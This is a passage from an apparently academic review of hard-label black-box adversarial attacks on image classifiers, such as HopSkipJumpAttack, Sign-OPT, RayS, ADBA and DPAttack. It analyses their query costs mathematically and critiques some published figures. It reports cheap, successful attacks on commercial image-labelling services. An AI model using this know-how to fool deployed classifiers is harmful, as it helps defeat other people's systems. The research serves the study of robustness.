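Swin is an exception to the rule about starting distances. After 2,000 queries on Swin, Sign-OPT's mean perturbation size was 53.4 for untargeted attacks and 44.9 for targeted ones. Random noise seems to be a poor starting image for this network. In Ma and colleagues' results, Sign-OPT's untargeted mean after 1,000 queries was 86.4 on Swin and 37.2 on ResNet-101. The poor start may explain why the gap between untargeted and targeted attacks is smaller on Swin, a factor of 1.7 for ARS-OPT and 2.4 for QEBA.

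The choice of target label probably explains some of the difference between the papers. Chen and colleagues drew the target at random from all the wrong labels. Xu and colleagues took the next class in ImageNet's list, which keeps related classes together (the dog breeds form one long block). Their target class therefore often looked similar to the original, which should make the attack easier.

### Tens of queries under an L∞ limit

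*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) still describes decision-based attacks as needing many similar queries, "often up to tens of thousands". This figure is fair for targeted L2 attacks but is now too high by a factor of a hundred or more for untargeted L∞ attacks.

The lowest counts come from DPAttack, which *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* introduced in January 2026. DPAttack builds its first perturbation from the image's frequency content, without using any queries, and then flips the sign of parts of it. RayS, from 2020, was the first well-known attack to work by flipping signs, and ADBA is a faster successor. The DPAttack paper compares all three in untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, with 200 images and an L∞ limit of 0.05.

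| | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success within 50 queries | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| Within 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| Within 200 | 51.0% | 71.0% | 75.0% |
| Within 500 | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| Within 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| Within 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Median queries | 263 | 102 | 39 |
| Mean queries | 522 | 249 | 180 |

The medians and means come from the runs with a budget of 5,000 queries. All three attacks succeeded on every image in those runs, so the figures are not lowered by omitted failures. DPAttack's mean is more than four times its median because a minority of images take hundreds of queries or more. On ViT-B-32, a vision transformer, DPAttack's median was 106 queries, compared with 186 for ADBA and about 400 for RayS.

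Small differences in this table mean little, because one percentage point is only two of the 200 images. Some of the paper's other success rates fall as the query budget rises. HopSkipJumpAttack's, for example, drops from 20.0% at 300 queries to 16.5% at 400, which can't happen if the longer runs continue the shorter ones. Its 21.0% at 5,000 queries also contradicts Chen and colleagues' median of 0.017 at that budget, so I would not use this paper to judge how far DPAttack is ahead of HopSkipJumpAttack.

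Much of the drop to tens of queries comes from a looser limit on perturbation size. On a 224×224 image, an L∞ limit of 0.05 allows an L2 size of up to 19.4, nearly four times the common L2 limit of 5. Under the L∞ limit, one version of DPAttack fooled ResNet-50 on 20.5% of the images within five queries, before it could have learned much from the network's answers. Under an L2 limit of 5, DPAttack succeeded on 44.5% of images within 1,000 queries and on 64% to 68% within 5,000, depending on the version. It therefore needs about 2,000 queries to succeed on half the images, about fifty times its L∞ median on the same network. In the same test, the Tangent Attack needed about 3,700 queries to succeed on half the images, and SurFree about 4,700.

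L∞ attacks also need few queries against commercial services. The same paper reports attacks on four image-labelling services, using ImageNet photographs and again a limit of 0.05. DPAttack succeeded on every image at Google Cloud Vision and Imagga, on 90% at Baidu and on 75% at Tencent, and its successful attacks averaged about 20 queries. At the 2018 price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries, that is about five cents an image.

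Query counts for targeted L∞ attacks have fallen much less. In September 2026 Yuan and colleagues tested their attack GuidedRay on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and randomly chosen target labels. They allowed an L∞ size of 0.2, which lets each pixel value change by up to 51 steps out of 255 and is easy to see. With one example picture of the target class, GuidedRay succeeded on 24.6% of images within 1,000 queries and 40.2% within 5,000. HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 18.3% and 35.5%. RayS, which starts by brightening every pixel equally and uses no picture of the target class, never succeeded.

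GuidedRay's success rate improved far more with extra example pictures than with extra queries. With 30 pictures of the target class, it succeeded on 50.9% of images within 1,000 queries, a higher rate than it reached with one picture and 5,000 queries.

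## Estimating a direction from yes-or-no answers in 150,000 dimensions

HopSkipJumpAttack, QEBA and GeoDA spend most of their queries estimating the boundary normal, the direction at right angles to the decision boundary. On a 224×224 image the normal has 150,528 components, and each query gives only one yes-or-no answer about it, so the estimates are poor. A typical HopSkipJumpAttack estimate points more than 85 degrees away from the true normal. A short calculation shows why the attack still works and how the query count depends on the image's dimension and the size limit.

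### The estimator

Before each estimate, HopSkipJumpAttack uses a boundary search to place an image, x, on the decision boundary. It then makes the estimate using slightly changed copies of x, called probes.

1. Draw B random directions u₁, …, u_B, each of length 1. In the first round B is 100.
2. Submit the probe x + δu_b for each direction, where δ is a very small number. Record the answer φ_b as +1 if the attack succeeds at the probe and −1 if it does not.
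3. Compute the average answer, φ̄.
4. Add up the directions, weighting each by its answer minus the average:

estimate = (1/(B − 1)) · Σ (φ_b − φ̄) u_b

If 60 of 100 probes succeed, for example, the average answer is 0.2, so the successful directions get a weight of 0.8 and the others a weight of −1.2. The attack then rescales the weighted sum of the directions to length 1, because only its direction matters.

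Each random direction has a component along the normal and a remainder parallel to the boundary. If the boundary is flat at the scale of the probes, the answer depends only on the sign of the component along the normal. Multiplying each direction by its answer flips those that point away from the misclassified side, so the components along the normal all have the same sign and their sum grows in proportion to B. The remainders point in random directions and mostly cancel, so their sum grows only like √B.

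Sign-OPT gets the same kind of bit in another way. It uses f(θ), the distance from the original image at which the label changes along direction θ. To test a small tilt of θ, it submits one image at distance f(θ) along the tilted direction. If the label there is correct, the boundary is farther away in that direction, and if the label is wrong, the boundary is closer. Sign-OPT's predecessor, Opt-attack, measured how much the distance changed, which took a full boundary search for every tilt.

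### Bias and variance

Chen and colleagues proved one theorem about the estimator's bias and one about its variance. The bias comes from curvature. If the boundary bends within the range of the probes, some answers no longer match the sign of the component along the normal, and extra probes don't average this error away. The theorem puts a floor under the cosine of the angle between the average estimate and the true normal:

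cosine ≥ 1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²)

Here S is the margin, and its sign determines whether the attack succeeds. ∇S is the gradient of S at the boundary point, and L is an upper bound on how quickly that gradient changes with position. The bias approaches zero as δ does.

The factor d² requires extremely small probes. A random step of length δ moves only about δ/√d along the normal, so even a slight bend in the boundary can outweigh it. Chen and colleagues therefore set δ to R/d, where R is the current distance from the original image. The dimension d then drops out of the bound, which becomes 1 − (9/8)(LR/‖∇S‖)². The ratio L/‖∇S‖ is an upper limit on the boundary's curvature. The guarantee is therefore meaningful only when the boundary's tightest bend has a radius larger than the current perturbation, and it improves as the perturbation shrinks.

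The variance theorem deals with a different imperfection. A boundary search stops slightly inside the misclassified region, never exactly on the boundary, so more than half of the probes get a wrong label. Chen and colleagues keep this imbalance moderate by matching the precision of the search to the probe size. At the greatest distance they allow, about 84% of probes get a wrong label. They proved that subtracting the average answer reduces the variance of the estimate once the average differs from zero by more than about 1/√B for B probes. With 100 probes, that means a split more uneven than 55 to 45.

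At a split of 84 to 16, the plain sum keeps 37% of the squared cosine it would have exactly on the boundary, and the corrected sum keeps 69%, if we treat the components of a random direction as Gaussian. The squared cosine grows in proportion to the number of probes, so the subtraction saves almost half of them in this worst case.

Chen and colleagues also tested the probe size by attacking a small ResNet on CIFAR-10. They tried probes from 0.01 to 100 times the size they recommend, and compared the estimates with the network's true gradient at six stages, from the 10th iteration to the 60th. The recommended size gave the highest average cosine similarity to the true gradient. Subtracting the average answer helped most when the probe size was wrong.

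Probes this small can fail against real services. At a distance of 10 from a 224×224 original, R/d is about 0.00007, and each pixel value changes by roughly 1/23,000 of a brightness step. A service that accepts ordinary 8-bit images would round the whole change away, so an attacker has to use larger probes. Li and colleagues, who introduced QEBA, use the rounded change in the sum instead of the intended one.

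### How close the estimate comes to the normal

Ma and colleagues derived the expected accuracy for Sign-OPT with orthogonal probes. The result also applies to estimates of the boundary normal if the boundary is flat at the scale of the probes and the image lies exactly on it.

Let w be the true normal, with length 1, and let u₁, …, u_q be q random directions of length 1, all at right angles to each other. Write β_i for the component of w along u_i. Each answer reveals the sign of one β_i, and the estimate is

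v = Σ sign(β_i) u_i

This is a sum of q perpendicular vectors of length 1, so its length is √q. Its component along w is the sum of sign(β_i)·β_i, which is the sum of the |β_i|. The cosine γ between the estimate and the normal is therefore

γ = (1/√q) · Σ |β_i|

Squaring gives

γ² = (1/q) · ( Σ β_i² + Σ |β_i||β_j| )

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j. Only two averages are still missing.

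The first is the average of β_i², which has a mean of 1/d. The squared components of w along any d perpendicular axes add up to 1, and because the axes are random, each squared component has the same mean.

For the second, we can generate a random direction by drawing d independent standard Gaussian numbers a₁, …, a_d and dividing each by the length ‖a‖ of the vector they form, so that β_i = a_i/‖a‖. The length is independent of the direction, so for i ≠ j the average of |a_i||a_j| equals the average of |β_i||β_j| times the average of ‖a‖². The average of |a_i||a_j| is 2/π, because the two factors are independent and each has mean √(2/π). The average of ‖a‖² is d, so the average of |β_i||β_j| is 2/(πd).

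There are q terms of the first kind and q(q − 1) of the second, so

E[γ²] = (1/d) · ( 2(q − 1)/π + 1 )

The next table gives the square root of this value, with CIFAR-10 for comparison.

| Probes | Cosine on ImageNet (d = 150,528) | Angle to the normal | Cosine on CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.021 | 88.8° | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.065 | 86.3° | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 78.1° | – |

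(The last cell is empty because 3,072 dimensions have room for only 3,072 perpendicular directions.)

Li and colleagues also get a cosine of about 0.02 for 100 probes at this image size. HopSkipJumpAttack draws its directions independently without making them perpendicular, but random directions are nearly perpendicular in so many dimensions. With 10,000 probes, the cosine would be about 0.20 for independent directions instead of 0.21 for perpendicular ones.

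### What the missing numbers cost

These cosines would be low even if the probes returned exact slopes instead of one-bit answers. Suppose each probe returned β_i, the slope of the margin along u_i up to a common scale. The best estimate would then be Σ β_i u_i, the projection of the normal onto the space the probes span. Ma and colleagues include the proof that no other combination of the same directions comes closer. The squared cosine of this estimate is Σ β_i², which averages q/d.

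With more than a few probes, the one-bit version achieves 2/π of that, or 64%, so an attacker who learns only signs needs 57% more probes to make up the loss. The dimension has a much larger effect, since going from a CIFAR-10 image to an ImageNet one multiplies the number of probes needed for a given small cosine by 49.

Exact slopes don't remove the dependence on the dimension d either. *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (2021) analyses minimising a smooth convex function using the slopes along q random perpendicular directions at each step. The guaranteed error after T steps is proportional to (d/q)/T. A larger q reduces the number of steps needed to guarantee a given error, but the total number of slopes, q times T, stays proportional to d.

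### From the cosine to the query count

Suppose the boundary is flat, so the minimum perturbation is its distance D from the original image. Moving from the original in a direction whose cosine with the normal is γ reduces the distance to the boundary by γ per unit moved, so the image reaches the boundary after a distance of D/γ. This perturbation is 1/γ times as large as the minimum.

To reach r times the minimum distance, the attacker therefore needs a cosine of 1/r. For more than a few probes, γ² is close to 2q/(πd), and setting this equal to 1/r² gives

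q ≈ (π/2) · d / r²

Getting within twice the minimum distance takes about 59,000 probes, getting within ten times takes about 2,400, and getting within twenty times takes about 600. The number of probes is inversely proportional to the square of the size limit, so halving the limit quadruples the number of probes.

The same picture explains why an estimate almost at right angles to the normal is useful. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/388 with the normal, so it would meet a flat boundary at 388 times the minimum distance, D. Using the Boundary Attack's median perturbation of 0.12 on ResNet-50 as a rough value for D, that is a distance of about 47. HopSkipJumpAttack's untargeted test runs started from noise at a distance of about 37, so the flat approximation gives at least the right order of magnitude there. With 100 probes, the cosine rises to 0.021 and the boundary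 is only 48 times the minimum distance away, at about 6.

### A limit for every method

A better way of choosing the probes or combining the answers could reduce these numbers only slightly, and a counting argument gives the limit.

After Q yes-or-no answers, at most 2^Q different sequences of answers are possible. The attack's final direction depends on those answers, so it can have at most 2^Q different final directions, even if it chooses each query in the light of all earlier answers. (Random choices don't help, because the argument holds for every fixed outcome of them.) Each final direction is good enough only for normals within a certain angle of it. For a cosine of at least c, such normals make up a share of all directions no larger than about

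(1 − c²)^(d/2)

If the true normal is equally likely to point anywhere, the attack needs enough final directions to cover a substantial part of all possibilities. Hence

Q ≥ (d/2) · log₂( 1/(1 − c²) ), approximately.

For a cosine of 0.5 in 150,528 dimensions, this comes to about 31,000 queries. The table compares the limit with the one-bit estimator.

| Multiple of the minimum distance | Cosine needed | Probes with the one-bit estimator | Fewest queries by any method |
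|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 59,000 | 31,000 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 9,500 | 4,400 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 2,400 | 1,100 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 600 | 270 |

So the simple sum of signed directions is within a factor of about 2.2 of the best possible. Most of the possible savings in queries must therefore come from knowing something about the normal beforehand.

Both columns of query counts are idealised calculations that assume a flat boundary and leave out the queries needed to find it. The last column also assumes no prior knowledge of the normal's direction and counts one bit per answer. A label out of 1,000 classes could in principle carry almost ten bits, but close to the boundary between two classes, usually only two labels appear.

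### The measured decline is faster than predicted

If the flat-boundary approximation held throughout an attack, the perturbation size would fall in proportion to 1/√Q, where Q is the number of queries, so four times as many queries would halve it.

HopSkipJumpAttack's perturbations shrink faster than predicted. In the untargeted ImageNet tests of Chen and colleagues, the median size fell by a factor of 4.2 between 1,000 and 5,000 queries and by a factor of 2.7 between 5,000 and 20,000. Xu and colleagues later also found faster shrinkage when they measured mean sizes at 2,000 and 10,000 queries, where the prediction is again a factor of 2.2. On Inception-v4, the mean fell by a factor of 3.8 for HopSkipJumpAttack and 5.5 for Sign-OPT. On Swin Transformer, the factors were 4.3 and 5.4, respectively.

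Comparing the sizes themselves, however, shows that the attack does no better than the theory predicts. The next table is based on the assumptions that the minimum distance is 0.12 and that an ideal attacker uses every query to make one estimate of the normal to a flat boundary.

| Queries | Idealised size | HopSkipJumpAttack, median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 9.75 | 5.3 |
| 5,000 | 0.83 | 2.30 | 2.8 |
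| 20,000 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 2.0 |

HopSkipJumpAttack's perturbations are at first much larger than the idealised attacker's, but the ratio between them shrinks as queries increase. The idealised attacker would need about 140 queries to reach a perturbation of size 5, while a smooth curve through HopSkipJumpAttack's medians reaches that size at roughly 2,100. (A straight line between the medians at 1,000 and 5,000 queries gives about 3,500, which is too high because the decline flattens.) The ratios depend on D, which comes from a different experiment and is uncertain. *GeoDA* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) gives a median of only 0.026 for DeepFool, a white-box attack, on ResNet-50. With that value, the idealised sizes would be about a fifth of those in the table and the ratios would be higher, but they would shrink in the same way.

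Curvature is the most likely reason for the slow start. On a flat boundary the normal is the same everywhere, so an estimate made at any point would do. HopSkipJumpAttack makes its first estimates at boundary points tens of units from the original, where the normal may be quite different from the normal at the nearest boundary point, so it has to estimate and move repeatedly. Rahmati and colleagues proved for GeoDA that, if the boundary's curvature is small enough and each normal is exact, the excess over the minimum distance eventually shrinks by a constant factor λ per iteration. This is faster than 1/√Q as long as the iterations stay short. Later, noise in the estimates becomes the main obstacle, and the decline should slow towards 1/√Q. HopSkipJumpAttack's factors do change in that direction, but three medians are too few to confirm the pattern.

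Each boundary search takes a roughly fixed number of queries, while HopSkipJumpAttack enlarges its batches as it runs. The searches therefore use a larger share of the first 1,000 queries than of the next 19,000, which also makes the early results look worse than the prediction.

The targeted runs fit the flat-boundary approximation even less well. Their median perturbation size fell by a factor of only 1.9 from 1,000 to 5,000 queries, slower than 1/√Q, and then by 3.5 from 5,000 to 20,000. An attack that starts from a photograph of another object evidently has to move a long way along the boundary before the calculation applies.

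On CIFAR-10, the decline levels off early. HopSkipJumpAttack's median untargeted perturbation on a ResNet was 0.56 after 1,000 queries, 0.21 after 5,000 and 0.13 after 20,000. Between 5,000 and 20,000 queries it fell by a factor of 1.6, whereas 1/√Q scaling would give a factor of 2. With only 3,072 dimensions, a few thousand answers are enough to estimate the normal well, and the perturbation can't shrink below the minimum distance to the boundary. On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues saw no levelling-off even after 25,000 queries. They conjectured that the number of queries needed depends on the image's dimension and the boundary's smoothness, which is consistent with the calculation here.

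### Gradients do not point just anywhere

The counting limit assumes that the normal is equally likely to point in any direction, which isn't true for real classifiers. Li and colleagues looked at subspaces with 9,408 dimensions, a sixteenth of the full image's 150,528. A randomly oriented gradient would have about 25% of its length in such a subspace, but in their experiments the share could reach 50%.

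Drawing all probes from that set helps the attacker because the smaller dimension improves the estimate more than missing part of the gradient worsens it. Li and colleagues state that the expected cosine at 100 probes rises from about 0.02 to about 0.06. Their formula gives closer to 0.04 with these inputs, but even that doubling matches the improvement from using four times as many probes.

HopSkipJumpAttack gets no such benefit from the regularity of real gradients. It samples its probes uniformly from all directions, so the cosine formula holds for any normal, regular or not. The regularity weakens only the counting limit, which does not apply to an attacker who knows roughly which directions to search.

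The number of pixel values is only a rough guide to how many queries an attack needs. At the same number of probes, the formula gives a slightly higher cosine for Swin Transformer than for Inception-v4, yet most attacks need more queries on Swin.

### How GeoDA divides its queries

With a limited number of queries, an attacker can make many rough estimates or a few good ones. HopSkipJumpAttack uses a fixed rule in which the number of queries per estimate grows with the square root of the iteration number. Rahmati and colleagues derived a rule for GeoDA from the geometry of the decision boundary.

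GeoDA's estimator is nearly the same. It adds Gaussian noise to a boundary point, multiplies each noise vector by the sign of its answer, and sums the results, without subtracting the average answer. It picks the strength of the noise so that about half the probes get a wrong label. In a test with 1,000 queries at one boundary point, noise that was too weak left every probe on the misclassified side, where the boundary search had stopped. Noise that was too strong also gave only wrong labels, because it ruined the picture.

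GeoDA then goes back to the original image and searches outwards along the new estimate until the label changes, so each iteration discards the previous direction. HopSkipJumpAttack instead adds the new estimate to its current position, which still reflects the earlier estimates.

Rahmati and colleagues bound the final error by two terms. The first, due to curvature, is λ^T·(r₀ − r) after T iterations, where r₀ is the starting distance and r the minimum. It shrinks only with more iterations. The second, due to noise, is proportional to

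Σ λ^(T−i) · r_i / √N_i

where iteration i uses N_i queries and r_i is the distance at that point. Later iterations shrink the errors of earlier ones, so an early error matters less than a late one.

For a fixed total number of queries, the second term is smallest when one more query would reduce it by the same amount in every batch, which requires λ^(−i)·r_i / N_i^(3/2) to be the same for all i. If the distances r_i are roughly equal, each batch should be λ^(−2/3) times the size of the one before. This rule is approximate because the distances fall a great deal in actual runs, particularly early on, which calls for batches closer in size.

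They set λ to 0.6 after trying several values on 10 images kept out of the main test. Each batch is then 1.41 times as large as the previous one. The first batch has 70 queries, the tenth about 1,500 and the fourteenth about 5,900. Those fourteen batches use up a budget of 20,000 queries. With the same budget, HopSkipJumpAttack runs 42 iterations, and its last batch has about 650 queries.

In Rahmati and colleagues' main test, on ResNet-50 with 350 images, GeoDA without a search subspace had a smaller median perturbation than HopSkipJumpAttack at every budget: 11.76 against 14.56 after 1,000 queries, 3.35 against 4.01 after 5,000 and 1.06 against 1.85 after 20,000. The two attacks also move differently, so the division of queries can't explain the whole difference. Its effect is better isolated in their separate comparison of GeoDA with all queries in one batch, with equal batches and with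 growing batches. Growing batches did best and the single batch did worst, although the single batch would have done best on a flat boundary. This is fairly direct evidence that curvature matters at these distances, since adding queries to a single batch can't correct for it.

The theory behind the rule is loose at realistic budgets. It relies on a bound on the estimator's error that falls like 1/√N, but on a full-size ImageNet picture the error allowed by the bound stays larger than the quantity being estimated until N reaches about 236,000. The cosine formula is more informative here. Because GeoDA starts afresh in every iteration, its final perturbation depends mainly on the last batch, and 5,900 probes give a cosine of 0.16. With a minimum distance of 0.12, a flat boundary would then be 0.76 away, not far from the measured 1.06. (With the smaller minimum distance from DeepFool, the agreement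 disappears.)

Ma and colleagues found the same trade-off in a different kind of attack. They ran Prior-OPT, which combines random probes with directions from a surrogate model, against Swin Transformer and varied the number of directions per estimate. Using fewer directions worked better early in the attack, while using more worked better late.

In ARS-OPT, Xu and colleagues also get more from each answer by using momentum to carry old estimates forward. They use the cosine formula to correct the length of each gradient estimate. If an attack measures the slope along its estimate v and takes that as the gradient, the result is on average E[γ²] times the true gradient, which is too short. Dividing by E[γ²] makes it right on average, so that errors from successive rounds can cancel. At 100 probes on a 224×224 image, this means multiplying by about 2,350, which also magnifies the noise. For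 smooth convex problems, they proved that the error of an idealised version falls like 1/T² over T iterations, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The distance to a real classifier's boundary needn't be convex, which may be why ARS-OPT's untargeted attacks saved queries on Swin but not on Inception-v4.

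## Finding the boundary: the cost of binary search

Each boundary search in HopSkipJumpAttack takes 26 queries on a 224×224 image, fewer than the 100 or more probes that follow. Searches take many more queries in attacks that measure the distance to the boundary along many directions, and several later attacks use fewer queries mainly by avoiding these searches.

### How many queries one search takes

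Each query of a boundary search halves the stretch of line that can contain the boundary. To shrink it to a fraction τ of the full line, the search needs

log₂(1/τ) queries, rounded up.

Chen and colleagues set τ to d^(−3/2) for L2 attacks and d^(−2) for L∞ attacks, which gives these costs.

| Image | Dimensions | Queries per search, L2 | Queries per search, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 18 | 24 |
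| ImageNet, 224×224 | 150,528 | 26 | 35 |
| ImageNet, 299×299 | 268,203 | 28 | 37 |

Moving from CIFAR-10 to the smaller ImageNet format adds only eight queries to an L2 search but multiplies the number of probes needed for a given small cosine by 49.

Binary search needs reliable answers, because one misleading answer sends it permanently into the wrong half. Chen and colleagues found that the attack became unstable on handwritten digits with region-based classification, a defence that labels an image by a vote over random nearby images. Close to the boundary, the vote can go either way and mislead the search. They therefore raised τ to 0.01, which ends a search after seven queries.

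### Why the search has to be so precise

At 224×224 pixels, d^(−3/2) is about one part in 58 million. The probes require this precision because they are so small. With a length of R/d, where R is the distance from the original, a typical probe moves towards or away from the boundary by only about

(R/d) · (1/√d) = R · d^(−3/2).

The search stops within the same distance of the boundary, so a fair share of the probes cross it.

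Suppose the search stopped after 20 queries instead, saving six. If the line meets the boundary at a right angle, the image could then be up to 56 typical probe movements from the boundary, and usually none of the 100 probes would cross it. All the answers would be the same, so subtracting their average would leave an estimate of exactly zero, and the 100 queries would be wasted.

Longer probes would allow a coarser search, but they make the estimate more sensitive to the boundary's curvature. Stopping the search two queries earlier requires probes four times as long, which makes the curvature term in Chen and colleagues' bound 16 times as large.

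Their rule makes the search more precise than necessary early in an attack, when the line usually meets the boundary at a slant. On a flat boundary, a perturbation 50 times as long as the minimum distance has a cosine of 1/50 with the normal, so the image's distance to the boundary is 1/50 of its distance along the line. The first few searches could therefore stop about five queries sooner without harming the estimate.

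### Five moves in the first 1,000 queries

In round t, HopSkipJumpAttack searches for the boundary, then submits 100√t probes to estimate the boundary's normal. It then steps along the estimated normal, starting with a length of 1/√t times the current distance from the original image, and uses one query for each length it tries. On a flat boundary, the first try succeeds whenever the estimate points even slightly to the misclassified side, so extra tries result from the boundary's curvature.

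The following count assumes that every first try succeeds and that obtaining the starting image uses no queries. A move ends when the next binary search brings the image back to the boundary.

| Completed moves | Probes | Search queries | Step queries | Total | Share spent on searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 838 | 156 | 5 | 999 | 16% |
| 16 | 4,447 | 442 | 16 | 4,905 | 9% |
| 42 | 18,450 | 1,118 | 42 | 19,610 | 6% |

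HopSkipJumpAttack changes direction about five times in its first 1,000 queries. The binary search takes 26 of the 127 queries in round 1 and 26 of the 675 in round 42. The L∞ version needs 35 queries per search and completes four moves in its first 1,000 queries.

Even if searches used no queries, the attack could not complete a sixth move in the first 1,000 queries, because the sixth batch alone has 245 probes. If batches started at 10 probes instead of 100, the attack could complete 17 moves in 971 queries, but searches would use 468 of those queries, nearly half. The search sets a minimum number of queries per move, which limits how much an attacker can gain by making rougher estimates more often.

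### Turning the attack into a search over directions

Opt-attack and its successors minimise the distance to the boundary over directions θ from the original image. In symbols, that distance is

f(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 with φ(x + λ·θ/‖θ‖) = 1.

Researchers call this approach ray search.

Unlike the label, which jumps from right to wrong, f(θ) is a number that usually changes only a little when θ does. In the Opt-attack paper, Cheng and colleagues show that this can hold even for classifiers built from decision trees, which have no gradients. An attacker can therefore minimise f with standard methods for functions that can be evaluated but not differentiated.

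But every value of f requires a search. Opt-attack shortens the search by starting from the previous distance, because a slightly tilted direction usually meets the boundary at a similar distance. It moves outwards or inwards in steps of 1% until the label changes, then runs a binary search inside that 1% interval. If the label changes at the first step, a precision of one part in a million takes 16 queries, compared with 20 for a binary search along the whole line.

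When Opt-attack has no previous distance to start from, it steps outwards from the original image at small intervals before it begins a binary search. A line can cross the boundary several times, and a binary search alone finds only one crossing, which may not be the first.

To estimate the gradient of f, Opt-attack tilts θ slightly in 20 random directions u and computes a slope for each:

(f(θ + βu) − f(θ)) / β, with β = 0.005.

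Dividing by β multiplies any error in f by 200, and the errors in the two values can have opposite signs, so the searches have to be precise. At 20 queries per value, the 20 slopes take 400 queries. The attack then tries several step lengths, which requires more searches.

### One query instead of a search

Sign-OPT replaces each of these searches with a single query at the old distance, which shows only whether the tilted direction is better. Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019) used 200 such queries per estimate and found that smaller batches gave noisy estimates, while larger ones took too long.

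Since signs require only 57% more probes than exact slopes, about 31 one-query signs do the work of 20 slopes that cost 400 queries.

The saving per update is smaller, because both attacks still have to choose a step length. Suppose each tries three step lengths, at 20 queries each. Opt-attack then uses 460 queries per update and gets an expected squared cosine of 20/d. Sign-OPT uses 260 and gets about 128/d, so its expected squared cosine per query is 11 times as large.

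This rough calculation fits the results fairly well. Cheng and colleagues report that Sign-OPT needs 5 to 10 times fewer queries than earlier attacks. On ResNet-50, Sign-OPT's mean perturbation size was 2.99 after 30,000 queries, while Opt-attack's was still 4.27 after 160,000.

The Sign-OPT paper also tested the one-query trick in ZO-SignSGD, a method designed for attackers who see scores. It ran ZO-SignSGD on f with full searches and then with single queries. The single-query version was much more efficient, so at least part of Sign-OPT's gain comes from the trick itself.

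A variant called SVM-OPT uses the same answers to find the shortest vector that agrees with all of them by a fixed margin. It performed about as well as Sign-OPT on digits and CIFAR-10. This is expected in high dimensions, where random directions are nearly perpendicular. If they were exactly perpendicular, the shortest such vector would be the sum of the signed directions, which Sign-OPT already computes.

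When each answer takes one query, ray search also becomes quite similar to HopSkipJumpAttack. Both attacks use most of their queries to determine signs and only a few to search, and Cheng and colleagues found them comparable on the same two datasets.

### Dropping bad directions after one query

The query that Sign-OPT uses to get a sign can also rule out a direction. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) uses it this way in an L∞ attack that changes every pixel value by the same amount, up or down. The attack flips the signs in one block of pixels and queries the model with the result at the shortest distance found so far. If the model still labels the image correctly, the new direction is worse and RayS drops it. Otherwise, RayS runs a binary search, which takes about 10 queries to reach a precision of 0.001.

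Such a check saves many queries when most candidates are bad. Sign-OPT, for example, starts from the best of 100 random directions. On average, only about five of them beat all the earlier ones (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2). If each search takes 20 queries, searching along all 100 directions would take 2,000 queries, while checking each one first reduces the total to about 200.

### Comparing two directions without measuring either

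*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) removes most of the remaining binary searches. Like RayS, it flips blocks, but it creates two candidate directions at a time and looks for any distance at which one succeeds and the other fails.

Suppose the best distance so far is 0.4, and the boundary is at 0.15 along candidate A and at 0.25 along candidate B. ADBA queries both at 0.4 and gets a wrong label each time, so it can't tell which is better. It then queries both at 0.2, where only A produces a wrong label. ADBA picks A after four queries, and 0.2 becomes the new best distance. If neither candidate had produced a wrong label at 0.4, ADBA would have dropped both after two queries.

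RayS would need 11 queries here: one to check A, nine to locate its boundary and one to reject B. However, it would locate A's boundary at 0.15, so later candidates would have to beat 0.15 instead of 0.2. ADBA makes less progress per update but uses fewer queries for each one.

Four queries is also the average that Wang and colleagues derive. Assume that the two boundary distances are independent draws from the same distribution, and test both candidates at its median. Each succeeds with probability 1/2, so exactly one succeeds with probability 1/2. The expected number of attempts is then

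1·(1/2) + 2·(1/4) + 3·(1/8) + … = 2,

at two queries each. ADBA-md, a refined version, tests at an estimated median instead of the midpoint of the interval.

The independence assumption is doubtful because the two candidates differ only in the flipped blocks. Wang and colleagues defend the assumption of a common distribution with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, but they misinterpret the result. Their reported p-value, below 0.000001, is evidence that the distributions differ. The derivation also leaves out pairs in which both candidates fail at the first distance, which use only two queries.

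Wang and colleagues' measurements are more useful than their derivation. On six ImageNet networks, ADBA averaged 4.3 to 4.8 queries per pair, and ADBA-md averaged 3.4 to 3.9. ADBA-md made less progress per round and needed up to 18% more rounds, but it used 6% to 20% fewer queries in total. RayS used 1.5 to 2.4 times as many queries on average as ADBA-md. These ratios are below the 2.5 that they get by comparing four queries with a ten-query search, as expected, because RayS searches only along directions that pass its check.

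ADBA can accept a direction that is slightly worse than the old one, because the stored best distance is only an upper limit on the old direction's true distance. When Wang and colleagues also compared each winner with the previous best direction, the mean query count rose by 7% to 18%, so the check uses more queries than it saves.

The next table compares the number of queries needed for one update, again with 20 queries per value of f and three trial steps for Opt-attack and Sign-OPT.

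| Attack | What one update includes | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack, first round | 26 for the search, 100 probes, 1 step | 127 |
| Opt-attack | 20 slopes, 3 trial steps | 460 |
| Sign-OPT | 200 signs, 3 trial steps | 260 |
| RayS | 1 check, then a search if the direction passes | 1 or about 11 |
| ADBA | comparison of two candidates | 4.3–4.8 on average |

How much an update achieves depends on the attack. RayS and ADBA flip one or two blocks of pixels per update, while the other three attacks adjust the whole direction at once. ADBA needed 50 to 170 updates per image on average.

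### Momentum

ARS-OPT, by Xu and colleagues, uses Sign-OPT's noisy gradient estimates but changes where the attack makes them and how long it retains them. It tracks the current direction θ and a second vector m, which accumulates past estimates. Each round has three steps.

1. Mix the two vectors into a look-ahead direction, (1 − α)θ + αm. The weight α follows a fixed rule.
2. Estimate the gradient of f at the look-ahead direction, using one-query signs, and measure the slope along the estimate.
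3. Take a short step from the look-ahead direction to get the new θ, and add a much larger multiple of the same estimate to m.

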